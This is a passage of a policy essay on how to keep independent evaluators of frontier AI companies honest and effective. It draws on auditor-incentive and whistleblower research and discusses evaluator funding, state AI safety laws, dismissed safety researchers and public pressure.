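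Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

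Governments could similarly charge frontier AI companies a fee and choose the evaluators themselves. But there are few qualified evaluators, and measuring an AI model's intentions is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

Donations can reduce evaluators' dependence on fees. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It still depends on companies for access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. It may also have a reason to find danger, since its work matters more if AI is dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Meeting that standard would not remove an evaluator's interest in finding danger.

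### Laws, whistleblowers and public pressure

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, so some states have passed laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of these laws and stop states from requiring independent evaluations. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part. Wiblin noted that Anthropic had reason not to trust the federal government with broad powers over it, but he thought the draft left the company largely free to decide when to stop.

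Whistleblowers can report problems that evaluators never see. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them and auditors 10 per cent. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent. Rewards seem to help, but they also give employees a financial motive to see wrongdoing. Fraud breaks an existing law, whereas an employee who thinks her company has underestimated a risk may have no violation to report.

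Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator can't easily tell what is missing. Legal protection for good-faith disclosures to approved evaluators would reduce that fear without allowing staff to give trade secrets to competitors.

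Wiblin argues that journalists, campaigners and objecting staff have achieved a lot with little effort, partly because companies fear losing employees who decide they work for "the bad guys". Anthropic's promise to rewrite its draft bill is some evidence for this. Public pressure gives a company a reason to change even if its leaders still believe they were right. It works best on things outsiders can see, such as a leaked bill or a broken promise. A team that quietly drops a cold-weather test faces no such pressure unless someone inside reports it.
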